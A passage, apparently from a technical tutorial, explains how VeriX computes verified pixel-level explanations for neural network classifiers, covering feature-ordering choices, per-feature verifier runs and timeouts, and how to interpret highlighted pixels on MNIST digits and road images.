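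The middle row also shows that the order of the checks can change the explanation. VeriX guarantees that no fixed feature can be freed on its own, but a different order might fix fewer features. Wu and colleagues choose the order by measuring how sensitive the output is to each feature. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is a follow-up, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that process each feature separately and add the results. With two classes, the order is easy to choose for such a network, because each feature's greatest effect on the margin doesn't depend on the other features. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first leaves as few fixed as possible.

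VeriX needs one verifier run per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit. If a run times out, VeriX can keep that pixel fixed without losing the guarantee, although the explanation may then be larger than necessary.

A person can read the result as a picture with the fixed pixels highlighted. For a handwritten 2, VeriX highlighted the strokes and also parts of the dark background. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs the bottom stroke to rule out a 7, and the dark pixels on the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3. On a road photograph, an engineer could check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the lane markings or on something irrelevant, such as the sky. However, the picture doesn't show the radius ε, and the free pixels are irrelevant only when each changes by at most ε.
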